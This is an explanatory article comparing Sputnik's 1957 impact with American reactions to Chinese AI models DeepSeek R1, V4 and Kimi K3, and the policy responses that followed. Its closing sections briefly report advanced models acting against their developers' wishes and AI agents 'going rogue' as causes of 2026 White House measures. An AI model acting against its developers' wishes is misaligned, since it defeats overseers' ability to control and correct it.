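# A demonstrated Chinese lead in frontier AI as a Sputnik-style trigger

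## What Sputnik proved, and why it could not be denied

A Sputnik-style trigger is an event that shows a rival country ahead in an important technology and leads a government to create or rebuild institutions within about a year. The name comes from Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. Within twelve months the United States had a civilian space agency, a new military research agency and a full-time science adviser in the White House.

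The Sputnik comparison returned in January 2025 with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) system, but Huw Roberts's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* (RUSI, 2025) found few meaningful parallels. Another Chinese system, Kimi K3, followed in July 2026. A closer match would need a demonstrated lead, meaning public evidence that a Chinese AI system can do something important that no American system can yet do. Sputnik is a well-documented case of a demonstrated lead, and it has a useful control. Less than six weeks before the launch, the Soviet government announced a feat by the same type of rocket, and the announcement changed very little in Washington.

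### A signal anyone could hear

Sputnik 1 was a polished aluminium-alloy sphere, 58 centimetres across, with four rod antennas. Asif Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year* gives its mass as 83.6 kilograms, more than half of it batteries. Two transmitters, at 20.005 and 40.002 megahertz, sent the short pulses that became famous as a "beep-beep". The satellite orbited the Earth every 96 minutes, at heights between 228 and 947 kilometres.

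The Soviet programme was mostly secret. Its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, remained anonymous in the Soviet press, and the government announced the launch only after the satellite had completed an orbit. But the Soviet magazine *Radio* had printed the satellite's radio frequencies, in round figures, in June 1957, with advice to amateurs on following a satellite, and the Royal Society in London had official notice of the frequencies by August, according to Wireless World's *Artificial Satellites of the Earth* (1957). British observers were still unprepared, because they expected an American satellite, on 108 megahertz, to fly first.

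Nearly any radio amateur could receive Sputnik's signal, the American amateurs' league noted in ARRL's *Sputnik 1's 60th Anniversary is October 4* (2017). The BBC's listening station south of London recorded it at a quarter past midnight GMT, on the satellite's first pass, according to Sponsler's *Sputniks over Britain* (1958). The radio company RCA taped it on Long Island at 8:07 that evening, less than two hours after word came from Moscow, by its own account in Radio Age's *Signals from Outer Space!* At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, an engineer who could find only static telephoned a friend from the local amateur radio club who had a better site for reception, according to ANCHOR's *Sputnik and Explorer*.

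A transmitter on the ground can also beep, so the proof that Sputnik was in orbit came from its motion, which changed the frequency that listeners received. The frequency rises as a radio source approaches and falls as it recedes. The shift equals the transmitted frequency multiplied by the source's speed of approach and divided by the speed of light. On the Monday after the launch, William Guier and George Weiffenbach, two physicists at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, listened with a 20-megahertz receiver and two feet of wire for an antenna. They heard a tone slide from about 1,500 hertz to about 500 as the satellite crossed the sky. That is a shift of about 500 hertz in each direction, which on a 20-megahertz signal implies a speed of roughly 7.5 kilometres per second, far faster than any aircraft. Guier and Weiffenbach recall in *Genesis of Satellite Navigation*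 that their estimate that evening was about right for a body in orbit close to the Earth.

Others reached the same result in other ways. By Sunday evening the radio astronomer Martin Ryle and colleagues at Cambridge were already measuring the orbit by two independent methods, using this frequency shift and the interference pattern between two spaced antennas. From 11 October radar operators at Jodrell Bank, near Manchester, picked up echoes from the orbiting objects, and the strength of the echoes fitted the sizes Moscow had announced. Sponsler adds that after the transmitters stopped working, Soviet scientists asked Jodrell Bank for its sightings.

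However, nobody outside the Soviet Union could weigh the satellite, and some Americans hoped the announced weight was a mistake. At a meeting of the National Security Council (1957) on 10 October, President Dwight Eisenhower interrupted a briefing to say that a senior Soviet academician had told the head of the US National Academy of Sciences that someone in America had put a decimal point in the wrong place. The minute-taker recorded no inclination to question the weight. On 3 November the Soviets launched Sputnik 2, with a dog aboard and a payload of 508 kilograms, which made a misplaced decimal point an unlikely explanation.

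### From a satellite to a warhead

Sputnik itself was harmless, but the rocket that launched it worried American officials. An object in low orbit travels at about 8 kilometres per second, while a warhead needs only about 7 to fly 10,000 kilometres. A rocket that can put a satellite in orbit can therefore carry an even heavier load between continents, which is why Sputnik's weight mattered. The American satellite project, Vanguard, planned a payload of about 10 kilograms, and Eisenhower admitted that the figure of 180 pounds (82 kilograms) for Sputnik, if correct, had astonished his scientists.

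Sputnik 1 was launched on a lightly modified R-7, which Korolev's bureau had built as the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile. Its engineers used the letters A, B, V and G for nuclear warhead containers and D for a scientific satellite of 1,000 to 1,400 kilograms. When that satellite fell behind schedule, Korolev, who feared that the Americans would launch first, replaced it with the small sphere, as Siddiqi describes. The rocket could therefore lift more than Sputnik 1's weight suggested.

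An American satellite would have been weaker evidence of missile capability. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, reminded the National Security Council that the United States had kept its satellite rockets separate from its military missiles, while the Soviets had combined the two programmes from the start.

Sputnik proved that the Soviets had a powerful rocket, but not that they had a usable missile force. In *The President's News Conference* of 9 October, Eisenhower (1957) conceded that the satellite proved "a very powerful thrust" in Soviet rocketry, but argued that without knowing a missile's accuracy, one knows nothing about its usefulness in war. Sputnik did not have to survive re-entry or come down near a chosen target, and one launch did not show how many rockets stood ready. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, nevertheless declared, "We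 now know beyond a doubt that the Russians have the ultimate weapon". American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*, which quotes Russell, adds that the Soviets only ever deployed four R-7s as missiles and soon withdrew them, because they took too long to prepare and were easy to attack. Russell had inferred too much about the arsenal from the rocket's power, and the same error later fed American fears of a "missile gap".

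### The same rocket, announced in August

After three failures, an R-7 had already flown 6,500 kilometres on 21 August 1957, from the Tyura-Tam range in Soviet Central Asia to the Kamchatka peninsula. Within a week TASS, the official Soviet news agency, made the success public. Its *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957) said that rockets could now reach "any region of the globe" without relying on bombers, which air defences could shoot down. For Americans worried about nuclear attack, the missile was worse news than any satellite.

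Siddiqi writes that Americans mostly paid little attention to the August announcement, and that those who did mention it dismissed the claim. It did make the front page of the *New York Times* on 27 August, though, and Rare Newspapers' *Soviet Union takes the lead in the "missile race"*, a dealer's listing for that issue, describes a headline three lines deep and three columns wide at the top of the page. Sputnik got a banner across all eight columns in both the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, according to American Heritage. *Time* observed that domestic matters, including the closing battles in Congress and the Teamster scandals, were occupying the front pages when the August announcement arrived. In New Zealand, a Christchurch paper put the news on page 13, under the headline *Russia Claims New Weapon*.

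US officials could not verify the Soviet claim of a missile test. The Army secretary, Wilber Brucker, told reporters that the Soviets had probably fired a research vehicle, a long way from a usable weapon, according to *Spectacular Success* (1957), a short item in The Press. When a congressional subcommittee asked the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) about the test, the agency's deputy director replied that the available intelligence could neither confirm nor deny it. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that the CIA director, Allen Dulles, told the National Security Council on 12 September that some evidence supported the Soviet statement, but that analysts had failed to find certain activities they would have expected. On 23 September he reported a probable flight test, still with no evidence of range or accuracy. Some analysts leaned towards believing the claim, based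 on the Soviet record rather than direct observation of the flight, because earlier Soviet statements of this type had generally rested on real performance, according to an assessment later released by the CIA.

A sceptical reader could also take the bulletin as bargaining, because TASS had announced the missile alongside a series of nuclear tests and a long complaint about Western conduct in disarmament talks, which were about to resume in London.

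By October, the satellite launch was treated as fact, while the missile test was still treated as a Soviet claim. In the first question at Eisenhower's press conference, Merriman Smith of United Press said that Russia "has launched" a satellite and that the Russians "also claim" a successful missile firing. Eisenhower said of the missile test that "we weren't invited to witness it". People outside the Soviet Union could observe the satellite without an invitation.

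The August missile test was more direct evidence of a weapon than Sputnik's radio beacon, but it moved fewer people. Differences in what outsiders could check explain much of that gap. Other factors may also have contributed, since a satellite was more novel than a longer-range missile and Sputnik 2 renewed public attention within a month.

### What officials knew and what the public felt

The US government expected the satellite. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), an article in the CIA's journal, traces the warnings. Intelligence analysts estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do so within the year. Officials also expected the first launch to matter politically. In May 1955, Eisenhower approved a policy paper predicting that the first nation to launch a satellite would gain considerable prestige,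 and his adviser Nelson Rockefeller called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower still chose the slower Vanguard rocket because he wanted a scientific project that would not disrupt work on military missiles. He also hoped to establish that satellites could lawfully pass over other countries.

The National Security Archive (2020) is more critical of the intelligence record and lists Sputnik among the Soviet breakthroughs that American intelligence missed. The two accounts differ partly over what counts as a warning. The CIA had estimated when the Soviets would be able to launch, but it had not predicted that they would or on what day, as it acknowledged in a 1958 review. Foreknowledge also did not remove every surprise, since Quarles told the council that Soviet skill in long-range rocketry was even greater than his department had believed.

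The administration did not foresee the reaction. Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". He had reasons for calm, including photographs from U-2 spy planes suggesting that the Soviets were not far ahead in missiles, but he kept these secret and so could not use them to persuade anyone. In the Senate, Stuart Symington demanded a special session of Congress and a missile "czar". Lyndon Johnson, the majority leader, began planning an inquiry on the night of the launch. He mocked the promise of a better American satellite by suggesting that it might come with chrome trim and automatic windshield wipers.

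Surveys suggest that the country as a whole did not panic, although many histories say it did, and Ryan and Keeley use the word "panic". The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed the surveys at a Washington seminar in October 1958, recorded in International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958). Six months before the launch, half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite, and in Baltimore only about 17 percent had a realistic idea of what one was, a share that hardly changed afterwards. In a Minnesota poll, 65 percent thought that the United States could put up a satellite within thirty days of the Soviet success. Gallup found 60 percent confident that Americans would make the next great advance. When the Opinion Research Corporation asked where the country stood, 13 percent said dangerously behind, 36 percent said behind but able to catch up,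 and 46 percent said at least level.

Michael concluded that any trauma had occurred in Washington, where officials took their cue from the newspapers, mistook the volume of coverage for the depth of public feeling, and then made statements that added to the confusion. The figures support most of this, but they also show that nearly half of one sample accepted that the country had fallen behind, a large concession to a rival even without panic. According to NASA's history of its origins, an informal analysis by the United States Information Agency, made within two weeks of the launch, found wide acceptance of Soviet claims to superiority, and near-hysteria in the United States that was unsettling friendly countries. The several polls are better evidence of what ordinary people thought than this informal analysis, but the analysis was probably more accurate about senators, editors and allied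 governments, who could press for new institutions.

### New institutions within a year

The administration's first decision was to keep its existing satellite programme, which the council endorsed as a good plan on 10 October. Pressure from Congress, a second and much heavier Sputnik, and the explosion of a Vanguard rocket on its launch pad on 6 December made that decision hard to maintain.

On 7 November 1957 Eisenhower announced the appointment of James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his special assistant for science and technology, and later that month he brought outside scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. The committee was soon asked to advise on the direction and pace of the space programme, according to the note accompanying the National Security Council's minutes of 5 December. On 7 February 1958 the Defense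 Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, today DARPA) to run advanced military research. Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act, which created NASA, on 29 July, and the agency opened on 1 October, three days before the first anniversary of Sputnik's launch. A defence reorganisation law of 6 August added a director of research and engineering at the Pentagon. The National Defense Education Act, signed on 2 September, put federal money into student loans and into teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages.

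### Four conditions

Four conditions may explain why the satellite led to all this when the missile announcement had not. They are this reference's own reading of the history, and none of the historians and officials cited above set them out.

| Condition | Missile test, August 1957 | Sputnik 1, October 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can observe the feat without trusting the rival | No. The missile flew over Soviet territory, and the CIA could not confirm the test. | Yes. A suitable receiver and a short wire were enough. |
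| It is hard to fake or explain away | No. Brucker could call it a research vehicle. | Mostly. Observers abroad measured speed, orbit and size; the weight was a Soviet figure. |
| It puts the rival ahead | Yes, if true. The American Atlas missile had yet to fly successfully. | Yes. The United States had no satellite until 31 January 1958. |
| It implies danger at home | Yes, directly. | Yes, by way of the rocket. |

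Observing a feat does not rule out other explanations for it. Anyone could hear Sputnik, yet the president could still wonder aloud whether a reported figure had a misplaced decimal point. Nor did the Soviet lead have to last to affect policy. The first American satellite, Explorer 1, went up less than four months after Sputnik, and Congress still passed the space and education laws. A layman would not have associated a small metal ball with warheads unprompted, but TASS had announced a Soviet intercontinental missile test in August, and the undisputed orbit made that claim much easier to believe.

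One historical case cannot show that every condition is necessary. Eisenhower's political weakness, the rivalry between the armed services and Johnson's ambitions all added to the reaction to Sputnik, and a more trusted or more talkative administration might have contained it. The conditions are best used as questions to ask about any supposed AI Sputnik. Michael's surveys suggest that the audience that matters may be a few thousand people in and around government.

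### Terms for the AI case

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that developers adjust by training the model on data. A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. The label has no fixed threshold, so a frontier model can become ordinary within a year.

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models, such as math problems or software bugs to fix. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. The tasks in a private benchmark are unpublished, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but also harder for outsiders to check the test.

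An **open-weight model**, such as DeepSeek R1, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Outsiders can repeat the tests on their own machines, much as amateurs in 1957 could tune in to Sputnik for themselves. If a company keeps the weights to itself, outsiders can only send questions to a service the company controls.

**Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The student can pick up much of the teacher's skill at a fraction of the original cost. If a Chinese developer had distilled its model from an American one, it would be unclear how much of the model's ability was the developer's own achievement, and Americans who wanted to discount a good result would have a reason to do so.

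## How DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 were received in the United States

DeepSeek, a start-up in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had released the first well-known model of this type, o1, a few months earlier but had not released its weights. DeepSeek published an account of its methods and let anyone download R1's weights, so researchers could run the model on their own machines. It also offered a free chatbot app that anyone with a phone could try. R1 therefore met the first of the four conditions, that outsiders can observe a feat without trusting the rival, about as well as Sputnik did.

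### From release to selloff

Investors took a week to react, and by then people in the technology industry were arguing online about whether to believe DeepSeek. On Friday 24 January, the entrepreneur Neal Khosla called the company a "psyop" by the Chinese state and accused it of faking its low costs to hurt American competitors. On Sunday, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that "DeepSeek-R1 is AI's Sputnik moment".

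*Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025) includes both posts. It was published on Monday 27 January, half an hour before the US stock market opened. At that point, investors expected Nvidia, the dominant American AI chip company, to open more than 10 percent down, a loss of about $350 billion. Huw Roberts, in the commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, put the day's loss across US technology stocks at $1 trillion.

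The market reacted to DeepSeek R1 once the public was using it, although specialists had been able to inspect the same model for a week. Many more people had noticed it over that weekend. The app had climbed to the top of Apple's download chart, and the public radio interview *OpenAI on rival DeepSeek and partnering with the government*, carried by WBHM, describes investors as shocked by that ranking.

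Roberts attributes the selling to two worries. DeepSeek's efficiency implied that good models needed less computing power than investors had assumed, and American AI companies faced tougher competition. A cheap model of the same quality from another American company would have raised both worries. The fall in share prices is therefore some evidence about the expected demand for chips, but little evidence of which country investors thought was ahead.

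President Donald Trump said the same day that DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call for our industries". OpenAI quoted the line approvingly in a Fox Business opinion piece, *DeepSeek is the newest front in the AI competition*. Within days, others were discounting the result. David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", talked about distillation and predicted that American companies would take steps to slow down "copycat models", according to Fortune (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported in early February that Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary, had accused DeepSeek of stealing American intellectual property, and that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, doubted the low-cost claims.

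### The $5.6 million figure

Much of the alarm concerned the cost of training. The famous figure of $5.576 million comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the general-purpose model that DeepSeek later turned into R1. DeepSeek counted 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s for pre-training, the main stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It added 119,000 chip-hours for teaching the model to handle longer documents and 5,000 for post-training, which shapes a raw model into a usable assistant. It then multiplied the total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

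DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on a cluster of 2,048 chips. That works out to about 54 days, which matches the company's statement that pre-training took less than two months. But outsiders had to take the number of hours on trust.

As DeepSeek itself stated, the sum also excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change or remove one component at a time to see what matters. It also leaves out the further training that made V3 into R1. It prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour, so it does not show the cost of owning a cluster and employing people to run it. Roberts judged the full cost "significantly higher". Similarly, *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on an open American model, notes that post-training and repeated evaluation take up a significant share of the effort and that a count of pre-training hours misses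 them.

Anyone could run R1, but nobody abroad could check DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure, and sceptics attacked it at once. Sputnik's weight had been equally hard to check from abroad, but the much heavier Sputnik 2 quietened doubts about it within a month. DeepSeek had no comparably quick way to prove its training bill. Many American readers had also mistaken the figure for the whole cost of catching up with OpenAI, which DeepSeek never said it was.

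### What OpenAI had told the government

Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with military and intelligence officials, described the surprise inside government at a Washington conference in June 2025. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, her team briefed senior officials, including some from the National Security Council and the Department of Energy. They told the officials that OpenAI believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek arrived five months later, according to The Washington Times (2025).

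OpenAI's forecast of how long its lead would last was about right. But Mulligan said the company had not expected a Chinese lab to be the first to reproduce the breakthrough. She called it a jarring moment for OpenAI, its competitors and the government.

OpenAI had sounded calmer in January. Its Fox Business piece said that, to people who know how the models work, it was not a huge surprise that someone had replicated parts of o1 after several months. This is compatible with Mulligan's statement in June, because the January piece was about when a rival would catch up and Mulligan's statement was about who it would be. OpenAI's interests had also shifted. In the week of the selloff it had a reason to play down a competitor, but by June Mulligan was addressing national security officials, for whom a Chinese rival is a reason to work closely with an American lab.

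Her account shows that an accurate estimate can still leave people open to a shock. The officials heard how many months it would take a competitor to catch up, and they seem to have assumed the competitor would be another company in California. The intelligence analysts of 1957 were better prepared in this respect, because they had at least estimated what the Soviet Union specifically could do.

### Was R1 a Sputnik moment?

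The journalist Fareed Zakaria went further than Andreessen, arguing in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* that the episode was in some ways a much bigger deal than Sputnik. Sputnik concerned one government programme, and few people in 1957 thought that the Soviet economy as a whole was technologically ahead of America's. DeepSeek was a private company that had done something impressive, cheaply, in what Zakaria considers the most important technology for the future, despite years of American effort to hold China back by restricting chip sales. Zakaria allowed that DeepSeek's true cost, its use of American models in training, and any hidden help from the Chinese government were all unclear.

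The export controls matter to this argument because they were designed to preserve a lead and had apparently failed. Aravind Srinivas, the founder of the American AI search company Perplexity, drew a similar conclusion from the engineering. Hetzner quotes him praising DeepSeek for storing numbers in an 8-bit format instead of the usual 16-bit one, which halved the computing requirement without losing accuracy. Srinivas saw this as evidence that Chinese developers were innovating as well as copying.

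Roberts disagreed on nearly every point. DeepSeek had trained its models on H800 chips bought before American controls on them took effect in October 2023, so R1 was a poor test of whether the controls would work. DeepSeek's founder had said that access to chips was the company's biggest challenge. Western companies had already experimented with many of the efficiency techniques, and since DeepSeek had published its work, they could now adopt the rest and use them on far more hardware. Roberts thought China was unlikely to surpass the United States in the medium term, as long as more computing power kept producing better models.

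He also described two ways a real Sputnik moment might happen. Chinese companies might use cheap AI so widely across the economy that Americans slowly realised they had backed the wrong strategy. Or China might pull ahead with a different type of AI, such as systems modelled more closely on the brain, while American companies kept spending on ever larger language models. Only the second would reveal a sudden, visible gap, as Sputnik did in 1957.

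The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, took a position between these. Its *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* called R1 "not a Sputnik moment, but a new chapter in the AI race". CSIS noted that three other Chinese labs had announced models around the same time and that the labs claimed these models matched or beat o1. It thought the Chinese government had probably coordinated the releases. CSIS warned that the next breakthrough could be a real Sputnik moment if Washington failed to adapt.

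The critics have the stronger argument, mainly because of the third condition. R1 reproduced, months later, much of what an American model could already do, so it did not put China ahead. After Sputnik's launch in October 1957, by contrast, the United States had no satellite for almost four months. The danger at home was also indirect, since R1 threatened Nvidia's share price and OpenAI's business plans but did not raise the prospect of a missile attack. Zakaria may well be right that AI matters more than satellites did, but that does not show that China had taken the lead.

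Part of Roberts's argument is now dated, though. He wrote that China would need breakthroughs in domestic chips to compete on equal terms. By mid-2026 Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company, had trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese-made chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, said this would have been "inconceivable" when the American export controls began in October 2022.

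### The year after R1

R1 counts as a Sputnik-style trigger only if it led to new or rebuilt institutions by early 2026. Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure, was the most conspicuous American project of the winter when R1 was released, but it came too early to count as a response. Trump presented it at the White House in the week of R1's release, before the selloff.

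In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan aimed at American dominance in the field. The Washington Times described the plan as one of several changes meant to help the country win the AI race, but added that many in the industry had treated DeepSeek as a wake-up call and then "hit the snooze button". Later that year Trump signed the Genesis Mission order, which directs the Department of Energy and other science agencies to adopt AI. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that 24 technology companies attended the mission's first official meeting in December. The order reflects the same competitive mood as the Action Plan, but Long does not connect it with DeepSeek.

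Neither measure resembles the founding of NASA. A more ambitious proposal predated R1. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for human-level AI its top recommendation. In late July 2025, half a year after R1, The Washington Times still described it as a recommendation.

Some officials wanted to act against DeepSeek and similar companies. During 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would in effect have required Americans to get a licence to access their products. It also circulated draft rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning, and the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models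 only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that officials who feared regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four proposals.

### DeepSeek V4 and the role of surprise

DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in April 2026. It cost $0.87 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and could run on chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) described V4's performance as frontier-level, but the model disturbed markets less than R1 had.

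One explanation is that people expected it. In January 2026, just before the first anniversary of R1, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that another "seismic shock" from China might be coming, according to The Star's *OpenAI expects another 'seismic shock' from China* (2026). People had been expecting a big DeepSeek release around the Lunar New Year, and by April they were predicting an impressive and cheap Chinese model.

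The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American systems, compared with five months in Mulligan's story. On these rough figures, V4 was further behind the leaders than R1 had been, although it was far more capable in absolute terms. Its muted reception is equally consistent with the idea that surprise drives the reaction and the idea that people respond to a rival's distance from the leader. The muted reception would be strong evidence that surprise matters more than ability if V4 had equalled the best American models.

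R1 frightened investors because cheaper training seemed to mean fewer chip sales. But the largest technology companies went on to spend more on AI, as Ji and Pedone point out in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Investors had seen this by the time DeepSeek released a second cheap model, so it gave them less to worry about. Kimi K3 is a better comparison than that second model because it was both close to the frontier and earlier than expected.

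### Kimi K3 and the claim that the American lead was gone

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, released Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any previous open-weight model. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5, its best public model at the time. Developers first noticed K3 through Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. K3 immediately ranked first in front-end coding, which means writing the visible parts of websites and apps. No Chinese model had led that ranking before.

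Unlike R1, K3 was not yet available to download. Moonshot promised the weights by 27 July, so for the first eleven days outsiders relied on Moonshot's own service, its published scores and the Arena votes to judge the model. Stocks fell before the weights were due, with the Nasdaq Composite down 1.4 percent on Friday 17 July. Shares in the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC fell 7 percent, although it had just reported a 77 percent rise in quarterly operating profit. The Japanese investor SoftBank, whose shares traders treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell 9 percent. Nvidia was down 1.2 percent in the early afternoon and briefly lost its place as the world's most valuable company to Apple.

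These falls are weak evidence of a national shock. Gordon notes that chip stocks were already falling before K3 appeared. The steepest drop he reports was almost 30 percent, in the Hong Kong shares of Z.ai, a Chinese company that makes a competing model. Investors would have had good reason to sell shares in a leading Chinese developer if they believed that powerful models were becoming cheap and interchangeable, but no obvious reason if they believed that China had overtaken the United States.

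The press made bolder claims. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* began, "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". According to the article, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, but K3 had caught up with models that had defined the frontier only weeks before. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote that K3 and a new Alibaba model had seemingly cut the lead from months to weeks, surprising many in Washington. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on".

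K3 came earlier than expected. Amodei and others had not expected a Chinese lab to approach the best American models for another six months, and Elon Musk had suggested the first quarter of 2027. Yet K3 moved share prices much less than R1 had, even though it was closer to the leading models, which suggests that closeness was not what mattered most. Surprise better explains why R1 moved prices most and V4 least. R1 changed people's view of which country could do this work at all, K3 did something they already expected, only sooner, and V4 arrived roughly on schedule. Three cases with so many other differences cannot prove this, and share prices are only one measure of a shock.

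Even the boldest articles did not claim that China had moved ahead, which would have gone well beyond saying that the United States had lost a commanding lead. Axios added that OpenAI and Anthropic were building newer systems that might restore some of the American lead. Moonshot itself conceded "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the two best American models. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Ji and Pedone that K3 was a good model but that a smaller OpenAI model was better and cheaper to use. He added that a company wanting to run K3 itself would need equipment costing $4 million to $6 million per rack. In September, Trump was still telling an audience in Washington that "we're leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

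### Sanctions, bans and an argument against regulation

Sacks, who had given up the title of AI czar but still co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers, responded within a day. "This is concerning," he wrote on X on 17 July. He said America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and added, "This is how you lose the AI race." Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed giving the government standing power to block frontier models that failed independent safety tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* presents his post as a reply to that proposal.

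Sacks had favoured light regulation for years, and K3 gave him a new argument for it. His reasoning has some force, since a US approval process cannot stop a Chinese lab from publishing its weights. But K3 is not evidence that regulation had slowed the American labs. Mandatory approval was still only a proposal when Moonshot released the model, and those labs were about to release stronger systems. Sacks also sounded more confident when he told Axios he believed the United States would win if it kept to Trump's approach.

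The people most alarmed by Sputnik in 1957 mostly wanted the government to do more, while one of the most prominent people sounding the alarm in 2026 wanted it to do less. A Chinese success in AI can be used to argue for public spending, restrictions on Chinese products or leaving American companies alone, and these three do not form a single programme.

On Monday 20 July Axios reported that K3 had revived efforts to limit Chinese models. Officials had stopped those efforts in 2025, but since then Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had been an important voice in the debate, had left, and security hawks had grown louder. Some of the people Axios interviewed expected procurement rules and public pressure on American companies rather than an outright ban. Sacks opposed the effort and accused the leading American labs, which he called a duopoly, of wanting the government "to eliminate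 their open-source competition".

On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government would examine the best-known Chinese open-weight models for signs that their makers had stolen American intellectual property. "We have the ability to sanction them because of this theft," he said. According to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026), such sanctions would have been the first to target Chinese model makers directly, and officials had by then distanced themselves from the report of a ban. But two days later, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that Trump was threatening to block American access to Chinese models. Beijing called the accusations baseless and the threats "technological bullying".

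Bessent based his threat on the claim that K3 was partly an American achievement, obtained by distillation. This response was very different from the one to Sputnik, because officials who think a rival copied American work will look for a way to stop the copying, whereas accepting that they had been out-built would give them a reason to build something themselves. Beijing could also retaliate by limiting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models. Reuters had reported earlier in July that Chinese officials were considering such limits, although on 17 July Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that the country would encourage open source.

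### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished a framework under which the government could review powerful new models before their release. The policy predates K3 and stems from an executive order of 2 June, which provides for national security reviews of up to 30 days (Fortune, 2026). In May the White House had called off the signing of an earlier order on voluntary reviews about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already flying in. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) observed that a few last-minute calls were enough to stop that order, even though it disclaimed any mandatory authority.

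The framework is voluntary, and the administration chose not to publish it, so the public does not know which models it covers or what thresholds apply, Fortune later reported (2026). The White House discussed it on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) links that meeting to incidents in which advanced models seemed to have acted against their developers' wishes, not to Chinese competition.

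Trump's AI framework would be an odd response to K3, because it states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, and K3 is an open model. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", Alibaba's family of models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of an oligopoly of closed American labs than of Chinese competition. Three weeks after K3's release, Axios described the question of what to do about Chinese models as "far from resolved".

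### What prompted the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, by coincidence the 69th anniversary of Sputnik's launch, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials: Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The reported sequence of events suggests that the task force had a cause other than a Sputnik-style trigger, even though Trump announced it less than three months after K3.

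In September Amodei called on the leading AI companies to slow down. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also wanted safety measures to catch up. Companies were reporting more and more cases of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) going rogue, and the appeals followed several high-profile incidents, according to PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026). At the end of the month the news site Semafor wrote of a panic in Washington, although Gold (2026), in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, expected the visiting chief executives to get a warm welcome.

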